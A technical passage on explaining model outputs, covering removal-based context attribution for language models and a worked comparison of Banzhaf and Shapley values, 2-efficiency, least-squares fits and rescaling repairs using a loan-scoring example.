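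### Finding what a language model's answer relied on

Removal has become a common way to explain the answers of language models. A user may give the model several documents along with a question, and want to know which passages led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this problem context attribution. They distinguish the passages that caused an answer from those that support it, because a model may misread a passage and produce a claim that nothing in the documents supports. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score each passage by leaving it out and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the original answer R:

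$$o_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where Q is the question, C all the passages and sᵢ the passage in question. This is an occlusion score with deletion as the method of removal.

Much of the research since then has tried to reduce the computation required, because a long prompt contains thousands of passages or words. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of deleting each token (a word or part of a word). The number of model runs they need depends on the error they tolerate, not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee holds only if the joint effects of many tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. It scores each earlier part of the run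 by how much removing it lowers the likelihood of a later action.

Most of these users don't need a total. For example, someone looking for a malicious instruction hidden in a web page only needs to check the passages with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues do rely on sums, but only within a paragraph. To save time, they score whole paragraphs, discard those with low scores, and then score the sentences in the rest. This works if the sentence scores add up to roughly the effect of deleting the paragraph. On a set of questions that require several documents, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the summed sentence scores and that effect. This supports using paragraphs as a filter, but it doesn't show that the two numbers are equal, since the correlation would be just as high if every sum were doubled.

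Redundancy is a more serious problem, because documents often repeat information. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, give the example of a question about an election survey report. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Hiding the first chart leaves the answer in three other places, so the chart appears unnecessary in a test that removes only one region.

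They measured how often this happens in long documents, using four models. The experiment used only 25 to 32 questions per model, selected because the model had answered them correctly and the answer appeared in more than one place. When they hid the place that the benchmark lists as the source, 76–94% of the answers were still correct, depending on the model. When they hid every place they had found, 20–53% were. Between 41% and 56% of the answers were correct after the first removal but wrong after the second. In a broader sample of questions about long documents, about one in five had a copy of the answer outside the listed source.

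Yuan and colleagues point out that removing one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, while removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend finding the copies and hiding them together. When they used a model to find the copies, the share of answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three models they compared.

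An exact total would not have solved their problem, because dividing the credit among four copies doesn't show that the answer depends on the fact they share. An exact total matters more to people who want to give credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a way to credit the sources behind an AI search engine's answers, and uses Shapley values because sources often overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of AI agents: if every agent has a clone that can do the same work, leaving out any one of them doesn't change the result, so all the scores fall to zero. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) studies the search tools that find documents for a language model. It treats a last contribution near zero as a sign that a tool is redundant, and uses Shapley values to divide the total benefit among the tools.

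Some users turn occlusion scores into shares. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides the positive scores by their sum. The method counts a passage with at least an average share as a source of the answer and attributes the rest to what the model learned in training. If no passage has a positive score, it attributes everything to training. Two passages that both state the answer could produce this result even if the model knew nothing about the subject beforehand.

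Running the model once more with all the passages removed would distinguish the two cases. If the answer is still likely, the model probably learned it in training. If the answer becomes unlikely even though every passage scored close to zero, the passages are redundant, and the analyst should remove them in groups.

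## Banzhaf values

An occlusion score depends on a single comparison, in which every other feature keeps its actual value. A Banzhaf value uses every possible comparison and weights them all equally. For each feature, the analyst takes every subset S of the other features, records how much the value function changes when the feature joins S, and averages the results:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

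For each of a model's d features, the other d − 1 features form 2ᵈ⁻¹ subsets. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, credits Owen with extending Banzhaf's voting measure in 1975 to games with any numerical payoff, which is the form feature attribution needs.

In the loan example, each feature can join four subsets. Income adds 20 points to the empty subset, 20 to history, 20 to collateral and 80 to history and collateral together, so its Banzhaf value is 140/4 = 35. History adds 0 to the empty subset, 0 to income, 20 to collateral and 80 to income and collateral together, so its value is 100/4 = 25. Collateral also gets 25. The three scores sum to 85, which is 15 points less than the gap.

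The same scores can be computed as differences between two averages. Of the eight combinations of features, the four that include income have an average output of 540 and the four that don't have an average of 505, so income's score is 35. Every run of the model therefore helps score every feature. For example, the output for income and collateral without history counts towards the "with" averages for income and collateral and the "without" average for history. These differences measure influence, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to the gap.

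### Where the missing 15 points go

A feature collects a group's interaction term only when it joins a subset that already contains all the other members. In a group of k features, the other k − 1 members are all present in one out of every 2ᵏ⁻¹ subsets. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, write the Banzhaf value in this way, as a sum of interaction terms:

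$$\beta_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-1}},$$

where m(T) is again the interaction term of group T. Income gets its own 20 points and a quarter of the 60 points that need all three features, which makes 35. History and collateral each get half of their joint 20 points and a quarter of the 60, which makes 25.

The members of a group don't always receive the whole term between them:

| Size of group | Banzhaf share per member | Shapley share per member | Banzhaf total for the group |
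|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 31% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/10 | 2% |

In the loan example, Banzhaf values assign only 45 of the 60 points that the three features produce together, leaving 15 unassigned. The values account fully for the points that need only one or two features.

Banzhaf and Shapley values are therefore the same for any model with two features, and for any larger model whose interaction terms each involve at most two features. Decision trees with at most two levels of questions meet this condition, because each prediction depends on at most two features. This may partly explain why the two methods rank features so similarly on tree models.

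With larger groups, Banzhaf values can sum to a tiny fraction of the prediction. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 100 points for meeting all ten requirements and nothing for meeting fewer. Each requirement gets a Banzhaf value of about 0.2, so together they account for about 2 of the 100 points. The Shapley values are 10 each. Failing any one requirement would lose the applicant all 100 points, so both sets of scores understate that loss, and the Banzhaf values are much further off.

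The sum can also exceed the gap if the interaction terms of larger groups are negative. In the model that gives 100 points when at least two of the three features are present, each pair has a term of 100 and the trio has a term of −200. The Banzhaf values count the pairs in full but subtract only 150 for the trio, so each feature gets 50 and the sum is 150. This model works like the committee of three under majority rule, in which each member is decisive with probability 1/2.

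If the sum differs from the gap, at least three features interact somewhere in the model, but such interactions can also exist when the sum matches, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a single feature's score, as they can in Shapley values, so giving up the exact total doesn't fix this problem. Naudot and colleagues give the example of three features and a value function that is 1 when one or two of them are present and 0 when all or none are. All the Banzhaf values are 0, although removing any one feature from the full set would raise the output from 0 to 1.

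### Merging two features

Banzhaf values satisfy a different condition called 2-efficiency. If an analyst merges two features into one, so that they are always present or absent together, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two separate scores. Merging history and collateral in the loan example shows the difference from Shapley values:

| Method | Income | History | Collateral | History and collateral together |
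|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, three features | 35 | 25 | 25 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| Banzhaf, after merging | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| Shapley, three features | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| Shapley, after merging | 50 | – | – | 50 |

The rule works because the outputs with only one of the two features cancel out. Take any subset S that contains neither history (b) nor collateral (c). Each of them can join S first or after the other, which gives four marginal contributions:

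$$[v(S{\cup}b)-v(S)]+[v(S{\cup}bc)-v(S{\cup}c)]+[v(S{\cup}c)-v(S)]+[v(S{\cup}bc)-v(S{\cup}b)] = 2\,[v(S{\cup}bc)-v(S)].$$

In the loan example, this is 2 × 20 when S is empty and 2 × 80 when S contains income, for a total of 200. Dividing by the four subsets gives 50. The Shapley value weights a contribution to S differently from a contribution to the next larger subset, so the outputs don't cancel in the same way.

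2-efficiency preserves only the merged pair's total. Income's score rises from 35 to 50 under Banzhaf and from 40 to 50 under Shapley, although nothing about the applicant's income has changed. Before the merger, income's average included the 20 points it adds to history alone and the 20 it adds to collateral alone. The merger removes those two cases and leaves only the contributions of 20 and 80.

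This is also why the condition doesn't produce an exact total. Merging income with the combined feature gives a score of 100, the sum of their two scores of 50, but the original scores of 35, 25 and 25 add up to 85. As Casajus explains, the sum of Shapley values stays the same when all the players merge into one. But when only some of them merge, the merged players' own total can change, as it does here from 60 to 50.

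The condition matters when a program splits one column of data into several. Many models can't take text as input, so programmers often replace a column such as occupation with a yes/no column for each occupation, a method called one-hot encoding. Suppose the applicant is a nurse and the baseline applicant is a teacher. They differ in only two of the occupation columns, "nurse" and "teacher", so the others get a score of zero. The Banzhaf values of the occupation columns therefore add up to exactly the score that occupation would have as a single feature. The same is true if the analyst averages the model's output over many reference applicants, because each of them differs from the applicant in at most two of these columns.

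Suppose the model's outputs are the same as in the loan example, with the "nurse" and "teacher" columns in place of history and collateral. Occupation has a Banzhaf value of 50 as one feature, and the two columns' Banzhaf values also sum to 50. Its Shapley value is 50 as one feature, but the two columns' Shapley values sum to 60, so adding up SHAP scores after encoding can overstate occupation's share.

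With Banzhaf values, income's score still depends on how occupation is encoded. When the occupation columns are separate features, the average for income includes the model's outputs for an applicant who is both a nurse and a teacher and for one who is neither. The encoding never produces either combination for a real person. The outputs for these combinations cancel out of occupation's total but not out of income's score.

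A date split into day, month and year can change in three columns at once, and 2-efficiency doesn't guarantee that the Banzhaf values of three columns sum to the value of the date as a single feature. If all three loan features came from one original column, their Banzhaf values would sum to 85, while the column as a single feature would get 100. Scoring the columns as one feature from the start is safer. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) defines group scores this way, adding the whole group at once to subsets of the remaining features.

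*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) recommends 2-efficiency when players can form subgroups. One example is federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data and the system may combine some of them. The paper also suggests that 2-efficiency may suit models with interactions that "cannot be attributed to individuals". This reason is weaker, because Banzhaf values also attribute interactions to individuals, though they give each member of a group of three or more a smaller share than Shapley values do.

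Casajus proves that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and gives a feature that always adds the same amount that amount as its score. Earlier proofs by Lehrer and others also assumed symmetry, and Casajus corrects his own earlier claim that none of his conditions was redundant. Lehrer had already shown that only one extension of the two-feature formula to more features satisfies 2-efficiency. Banzhaf and Shapley values agree for two features, so the choice between them depends on whether, with more features, the scores should satisfy 2-efficiency or sum to the prediction.

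### Fitting an additive model to the outputs

Another way to compare the two rules is to ask how well each set of scores reproduces the model's outputs. An additive approximation predicts v(S) by starting from a constant, the intercept, and adding the score of each feature in S. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, looked for the additive function closest to any given function of yes/no variables. They measured closeness by the squared error over all combinations, so the problem is

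$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl(v(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The slopes of the best fit, β₁ to β_d, are the Banzhaf values. The KernelSHAP fit has to be exact for the empty subset and the full set, and it weights the other subsets by size. Its slopes are the Shapley values, a result that Marichal and Mathonet trace to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

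For the loan example, the fits look like this:

| Features available | v(S) | Banzhaf slopes, best intercept (−20) | Shapley slopes, intercept 0 | Shapley slopes, best intercept (−27.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −20 | 0 | −27.5 |
| a | 20 | 15 | 40 | 12.5 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 30 | 2.5 |
| a, b | 20 | 40 | 70 | 42.5 |
| a, c | 20 | 40 | 70 | 42.5 |
| b, c | 20 | 30 | 60 | 32.5 |
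| a, b, c | 100 | 65 | 100 | 72.5 |
| Total squared error | | 2,600 | 8,800 | 2,750 |

The Shapley fit has more than three times the error of the Banzhaf fit. Almost all the extra error comes from fixing the intercept at 0. With the same slopes and a free intercept, the error falls from 8,800 to 2,750, which is 150 more than the minimum. The loan model stays close to the baseline until all three features are present, so an additive function that is exact with no features and with all three overestimates every output in between by 20 to 50 points.

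With three features, the Shapley fit gives equal weight to all subsets between the empty and full sets, so it differs from the Banzhaf fit only in having to be exact on those two sets. The weights start to differ with four features, when each pair counts half as much as each single feature or trio. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, print the reciprocals of the correct weights, which would give pairs twice the weight. Anyone who copies their formula will get wrong Shapley values for some models with four or more features.

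The Banzhaf fit has a smaller total error than the Shapley fit, but it gets wrong the two outputs that matter most for explaining this applicant's score. It predicts 565 for the applicant instead of 600, which is its largest error, and 480 for the baseline instead of 500. The Banzhaf values sum to the difference between these two predictions, which is 85 instead of 100. The Shapley fit gets both outputs right. A low total error matters to someone who wants to estimate what the model would do with various combinations of features.

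Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue that requiring attributions to sum exactly to the prediction makes a faithful fit harder, and they leave the intercept free. They also try powers of the error other than the square. The squared error gives the Banzhaf value, and for more than two features it is the only power they study that preserves linearity. Higher powers penalise the largest errors more heavily, but the scores for a sum of two models may then differ from the sum of the two models' scores.

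Li and colleagues also use a result that explains why Banzhaf and Shapley values can rank features in the same order. Each set of values equals the slopes of a weighted fit plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The fit excludes the outputs with no features and with all features. For the loan, the slopes are 20 for income and 10 each for history and collateral. Adding 15 to each gives the Banzhaf values, and adding 20 gives the Shapley values. With three features, both fits use the same weights, so the rankings always agree. With four or more, they can differ. If the lender adds years at the same address, worth 28 points whatever else is in the application, the address ranks above history and collateral under Banzhaf (28 against 25) but below them under Shapley (28 against 30).

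**Estimating the scores.** The fit can also estimate Banzhaf values when there are too many subsets to try. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) draws random subsets, runs the model on each subset and its complement, and fits the scores to those outputs. It codes each feature as +½ if present and −½ if absent. Over all the subsets, these feature columns are uncorrelated, so each slope can be calculated separately and is correct without an intercept.

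They compared this method with two that average random samples directly, on eight data sets with between 8 and 241 features. Each method could run the model 20 times per feature. On German credit data with 20 features, the median squared error, as a fraction of the squared size of the true scores, was 0.0009 for the new method, 0.0158 for direct averaging with separate samples for each feature, and 0.0511 for direct averaging with samples shared by all features. The theoretical guarantee weakens as interactions account for more of the model's behaviour, because the outputs then lie further from any additive fit.

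Hammer and Holzman's abstract covers any real-valued function of yes/no variables, so the basic result is older and more general than suggested by Liu, Witter and colleagues, who write that it covered only functions whose outputs are 0 or 1 and never fall when a variable is added. Liu, Witter and colleagues add a fast way to estimate the fit from a sample. Unlike KernelSHAP, their method doesn't force the scores to reach a total, so a feature that the sample hardly covers doesn't automatically get whatever is missing. This also means the sum can't be used as a check.

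### Why only one semivalue has an exact total

Occlusion, Banzhaf and Shapley values are all semivalues, which average a feature's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the subset it joins:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k} w_k = 1.$$

The weights can't be negative. The condition on the right makes the score an average, so a feature that always adds 50 points gets 50. Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson (2013), in *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process*, derive another semivalue from a procedure that consults voters in random order until those consulted could win the vote. This semivalue gives more weight to larger subsets.

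In the loan example, income adds 20 points to the empty subset, an average of 20 when one other feature is present, and 80 when both are. History and collateral each add 0, an average of 10, and 80. The rules differ only in how much weight they give these three numbers:

| Rule | No others present | One other | Two others | Income | History | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
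| Each feature alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 85 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Pritchard and colleagues | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 50 | 43⅓ | 43⅓ | 136⅔ |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) points out that Shapley gives each subset size the same total weight, while Banzhaf gives more total weight to medium-sized subsets because there are more of them. The difference grows with the number of features. With 20 features, about 94% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets with 6 to 13 of the other 19 features, compared with 40% of the Shapley weight. The subset containing all 19 gets 1/20 of the Shapley weight but only 1/524,288 of the Banzhaf weight. A Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding the feature, but nearly all of that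 average comes from inputs in which the baseline has replaced a large part of the real applicant.

Dubey and colleagues prove that for every semivalue that applies consistently to any number of features, a feature's score is its expected marginal contribution when each other feature is independently present with probability t. The number t is itself drawn from a fixed probability distribution between 0 and 1. For Banzhaf values t is always 1/2, for occlusion it is always 1, and for Shapley values it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

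They conclude that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always sum to the gap. This follows from how semivalues divide interaction terms. A feature in a group of k receives the group's term when the other k − 1 members are all present, which has probability tᵏ⁻¹, so the members' combined share of the term is k times the average of tᵏ⁻¹. They receive exactly the whole term only if that average is 1/k, which is 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for trios. Only the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value, has the right average for every k. Banzhaf fixes t at 1/2, which gives the right average for pairs but 1/4 instead of 1/3 for trios.

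Another semivalue can reach the right total for one model. If each of the other features is present with probability of about 0.565, the loan scores are roughly 39.1 for income and 30.4 each for history and collateral, which sum to 100 before rounding. But the same probability produces a total of about 147 for the model in which any two of three features are enough for 100 points. Choosing a new probability for every prediction would make each total exact but break linearity, as would multiplying the loan's Banzhaf values by 100/85.

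## Rescaling scores so that they add up

There are two common ways to make scores add up after calculating them. One is to multiply every score by the same number, such as 100/85 for the loan's Banzhaf values. The other is to add the same amount to every score. *The Least Square Nucleolus is a Normalized Banzhaf Value* credits both methods to Hammer and Holzman, while *Individual weighted excess and least square values* credits the multiplication to Dubey and Shapley.

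The proportional repair multiplies each Banzhaf value by the gap divided by the sum of all the values. The result is the normalised Banzhaf value:

$$\beta_i^{\text{prop}} = \frac{v(N)}{\sum_j \beta_j}\,\beta_i.$$

The additive repair divides the shortfall, which is the gap minus the sum, equally among the d features:

$$\beta_i^{\text{add}} = \beta_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_j \beta_j\Bigr).$$

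In the loan example, the shortfall is 15 points:

| Scores | Income | History | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf values | 35 | 25 | 25 | 85 |
| Proportional repair | 41.2 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 100 |
| Additive repair | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Shapley values | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

With three features, the additive repair always gives the Shapley values. Only the term for all three features together has points left over, and every feature belongs to that group, so an equal division gives the points to the right features. With more features, some groups leave others out. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* works out the general amount: for a group T with k members, the additive repair gives every feature, including those outside the group,

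$$\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{2^{k-1}}\Bigr)\,m(T).$$

This is zero for single features and pairs.

Raw Banzhaf values satisfy symmetry, linearity and the null-feature rule. Shapley's theorem shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three and also sums to the exact total, so a correction that gives any other scores with that total must break at least one of them. The proportional correction breaks linearity, and the additive correction breaks the null-feature rule.

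Both repairs also lose 2-efficiency, the condition that sets Banzhaf values apart. The scores of history and collateral sum to 58.8 after the proportional repair and 60 after the additive one, but if the analyst merges the two features first, the merged feature scores 50 under either repair. The scores also lose their direct meaning. Income's score of 41.2 after the proportional repair, for example, is no longer the difference between the average outputs with and without income.

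### Multiplying every score

Many models are sums of smaller ones. A boosted tree model, for example, adds up the outputs of many trees. Because Shapley values and raw Banzhaf values satisfy linearity, software can explain each tree separately and add the scores. Suppose one tree gives 100 points for income, and another gives 100 points if income, history and collateral are all present:

| Calculation | Income | History | Collateral | Total |
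|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree, rescaled | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second tree, rescaled | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Sum of the rescaled scores | 133.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 200 |
| Whole model, rescaled once | 142.9 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 200 |

Both methods reach the right total, but income's score differs by almost 10 points. If a programmer replaced the two trees with one larger tree that always returned the same output as the pair, rescaling tree by tree would change income's score from 133.3 to 142.9. Adding up the raw scores of all the trees and rescaling once at the end is safer, because the result doesn't depend on how the model is split into trees.

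*Axiomatizations of the normalized Banzhaf value and the Shapley value* (van der Laan and van den Brink, 1998) notes that the normalised value fails some of the axioms behind the Banzhaf value, and proposes new ones that characterise it. *Core Concepts for Share Vectors* (van den Brink and van der Laan, 1999) gives a related result for shares, which are scores divided by their total. When the raw scores have a positive sum, four conditions determine the normalised Banzhaf shares. The shares sum to 1, null features get 0, interchangeable features get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are a weighted average of the shares for each model.

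The weights in that average are the sums of the raw Banzhaf values. In the example, they are 100 for the first tree and 75 for the second. Income has a share of 1 in the first tree and 1/3 in the second, so its share in the whole model is (100 + 25)/175, or 71.4%. Shapley shares follow the same rule, but the weights are the gaps, which are 100 for both trees, so income's share is 66.7%.

Van den Brink and van der Laan write that the right weights depend on the application. For explaining a prediction, the gaps are easier to defend as weights than the raw sums. Each tree contributes 100 points, and the raw sums give the second tree less weight only because its points require three features at once. The weighted-average condition accurately describes rescaling, but it gives an analyst little reason to rescale.

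**Changes of sign.** The multiplying factor can be negative or extremely large. Suppose that asking for a large loan costs an applicant some points as a penalty, but that an applicant who asks for one and has a clean history and collateral also gets 100 points. Small changes in the penalty have drastic effects on the rescaled scores of an applicant with all three features:

| Penalty | Gap | Raw scores (large loan, history, collateral) | Raw sum | Factor | Rescaled scores |
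|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 26 | −49, 25, 25 | 1 | 26 | −1,274, 650, 650 |
| 75 | 25 | −50, 25, 25 | 0 | undefined | none |
| 76 | 24 | −51, 25, 25 | −1 | −24 | 1,224, −600, −600 |
| 80 | 20 | −55, 25, 25 | −5 | −4 | 220, −100, −100 |
| 100 | 0 | −75, 25, 25 | −25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a penalty of 80, rescaling flips the sign of every score. The large loan appears to raise the prediction by 220 points, while history and collateral appear to lower it. The Shapley values are about −46.7 for the loan and 33.3 each for history and collateral. With a penalty of 100, the gap is zero, so rescaling sets every score to zero.

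Voting theorists didn't face this problem. An extra yes vote never hurts a proposal, so no member's raw score is negative, and the sum is positive whenever a proposal can pass. But a model's features often lower its output, so an analyst who rescales should at least check that the scaling factor is positive and not far from 1.

Rescaled scores for different predictions don't share a unit, because the scaling factor varies. It is about 1.18 for the loan example and 51.2 for the lender that requires all ten conditions. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* offers some support for seeing rescaling as a mere change of units, since it characterises both voting indices up to a zero and a unit of scale and then fixes these with simple normalising axioms, but a unit has to be the same for every case.

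The normalised score can also be misleading when all the raw scores are positive. In an example from voting theory, the largest member of a five-member committee seems to gain power by giving up a vote.

In that committee, with 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes and 9 needed to pass a proposal, the normalised score breaks another condition. Felsenthal and Machover require that a member with a veto get at least 1/k of the prize, where k is the number of members in the smallest group that can win. The member with 6 votes has a veto, since the others have only 7 votes between them. It can win with just the member with 4, so k is 2 and it should get at least half. Its normalised Banzhaf score is 9/19, or about 47%, while its Shapley value is 55%.

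Felsenthal later showed that seven well-known indices whose scores add up exactly, including Shapley and Shubik's, each violate at least one of the conditions he considers reasonable for dividing a prize. One condition, which the normalised Banzhaf value satisfies but the Shapley value violates, is that adding a member with a veto should not change the ratios among the other members' scores. Suppose the lender starts requiring proof of identity, and any applicant without it gets 500. The raw Banzhaf values of income, history and collateral all halve, so income's score remains 1.4 times history's, and rescaling preserves this ratio. The Shapley values of income and history fall from 40 and 30 to 25 and about 21.7, so their ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.15.

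### Adding the same amount to every score

Suppose a model gives 100 points only if income, history and collateral are all present, and ignores a fourth feature. The raw Banzhaf values are 25, 25, 25 and 0, so the shortfall is 25 points. The additive repair splits the shortfall equally, adding 6.25 points to each feature. The first three features then get 31.25 each, and the ignored feature gets 6.25.

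Alonso-Meijide and colleagues present the same example as a vote. They print the ignored member's score as 0.1875, which would make the four scores sum to 1.125 instead of 1. The correct score is 0.0625.

If the form had 97 ignored fields instead of one, each would get only 0.25 points, but together they would get 24.25. If one of those fields were the applicant's sex, an auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, from its non-zero score that the model uses it. When the raw scores sum to more than the gap, ignored features get negative scores. For example, if any two of the three relevant features are enough for the 100 points, the raw scores are 50 for each relevant feature and 0 for the ignored one, and the repaired scores are 37.5 and −12.5.

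Subtracting the same amount from every score to make them add up can even make a helpful feature look harmful. In a five-player game that Alonso-Meijide and colleagues take from earlier work, the weakest player never lowers the value of a group it joins and has a raw score of 0.0375. The raw scores sum to 2.4 but should sum to 2, so each score drops by 0.08 and the weakest player's becomes −0.0425.

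Their remedy is to stop subtracting from a score once it reaches zero and subtract the rest from the other players' scores. In their example, this gives the two weakest players 0 and keeps the total at 2. It also solves the problem of the −12.5, but it has no effect when the scores have to go up, so the ignored feature in the first example keeps its 6.25 points.

An analyst could also leave out every feature whose raw score is exactly zero, much as ESENSC leaves out features that have no effect either alone or when removed. The three relevant features then get 33.3 each and the fourth gets 0. But if the fourth feature adds even 0.01 points to the model's output, it gets a full share of the shortfall. Its score rises from 0 to 6.26, and the others fall to 31.25.

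For occlusion scores, the final numbers can come entirely from the repair. One example is the lender that gives 100 points for either a clean history or collateral and ignores income. For an applicant with all three features, every occlusion score is 0, so the proportional repair is impossible. The additive repair gives each feature 33.3 points, including income, while the Shapley values are 50 for history, 50 for collateral and 0 for income.

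### The additive repair as a best fit

There is a more principled reason for the additive repair. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, in *The Least Square Prenucleolus and the Least Square Nucleolus*, asked how to divide a total so that the groups of players are as equally satisfied as possible. They measured a group's dissatisfaction by the difference between what it could earn alone, v(S), and what its members would receive. Minimising the variance of these differences has the same solution as

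$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{S \subseteq N}\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i = v(N).$$

The additive repair of the Banzhaf value gives the additive approximation that comes closest to the model's outputs over all subsets of features, among those that are exact for the baseline and the full input. KernelSHAP solves the same problem with weights that depend on subset size, which gives the Shapley values.

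*The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) allows any such weights, which gives a family of exact rules. *Consistency for the additive efficient normalization of semivalues* shows that the additive repair of any semivalue belongs to this family.

Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails the dummy axiom, which includes the null-feature rule. In the example with the ignored feature, the total squared error over the 16 subsets is 33,333 for the Shapley values and 33,125 for the repaired scores. The fit gives points to the ignored feature because this slightly reduces the overestimates for subsets that contain only one or two of the relevant features. The 0.6% improvement is too small to justify crediting a feature that the model doesn't use.

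Their rule instead guarantees a kind of monotonicity. If one player adds at least as much as another, on average, to the groups that contain neither, it gets at least as high a score. The Shapley value doesn't guarantee this. In the loan example with the address feature worth 28 points, the repaired scores are 38.75 for income, 28.75 each for history and collateral, and 31.75 for the address, which keeps the Banzhaf order. But the address adds exactly 28 points to every subset, so its repaired score is 3.75 points too high.

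### What happens to the ranking

The additive repair preserves the differences between scores, so it never changes their order. The proportional repair preserves their ratios, so it keeps the order if the factor is positive and reverses it if the factor is negative. Neither repair therefore helps someone who uses the scores only to rank the features of one prediction, for example to find the three most important.

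The additive repair can still change a ranking by absolute size, which many charts use. In the five-player game, it changes the scores of the two weakest players from 0.0375 and 0.0875 to −0.0425 and 0.0075, so a chart sorted by absolute size would swap them. The proportional repair keeps the order of absolute sizes unless the factor is zero.

Rescaling also affects comparisons between predictions, since each prediction has its own factor or shortfall. An analyst might rank the features for the whole model by averaging their absolute scores over many applicants. After the proportional repair, applicants whose predictions depend on large groups of features will usually count for more in the average, because their raw sums fall furthest short of the gap. The ranking for the whole model can then change even if each applicant's ranking stays the same.

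### Correcting estimates of Shapley values

The additive repair is much easier to justify when the scores are estimates of Shapley values. The true values sum to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so any shortfall must come from the estimation. Some estimators, such as KernelSHAP, impose the exact total during the calculation, but others need a correction afterwards.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a neural network to estimate the Shapley values of another model. The network learns from many inputs and subsets of their features, then produces all the scores for a new input in one step. On data sets of census records, news articles and company bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model being explained per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

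The network's training objective is the KernelSHAP fit, which leaves out the empty and full sets. Unless something else enforces the total, the scores need not add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two sets. In the loan example, a network that minimised this objective perfectly would output 16 for income and 6 each for history and collateral, which sum to 28 instead of 100. Adding a third of the missing 72 points to each score gives 40, 30 and 30, the exact Shapley values. Splitting the missing amount equally works for any number of features because the weights in the fit depend only on subset size, so leaving out the total shifts every score by the same amount.

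A real network also makes other errors, but Jethani and colleagues prove that the additive correction never increases the sum of squared errors relative to the true Shapley values. The correction moves the estimates to the nearest scores with the right total, and the true values also have that total. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of squared errors therefore falls by the squared shortfall divided by the number of features. The formula in the main text is correct, but the appendix prints a minus sign in place of the plus.

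Suppose the estimates for the loan are 44, 24 and 26. They sum to 94, so the correction adds 2 to each:

| Scores | Income | History | Collateral | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Shapley values | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Estimates | 44 | 24 | 26 | 68 |
| After the additive correction | 46 | 26 | 28 | 56 |
| After the proportional correction | 46.8 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 71.8 |

The additive correction reduces the total squared error by 6²/3 = 12, but income's error grows from 4 to 6. The guarantee applies only to the total, not to each score. The proportional correction has no such guarantee, and here it makes the estimates worse.

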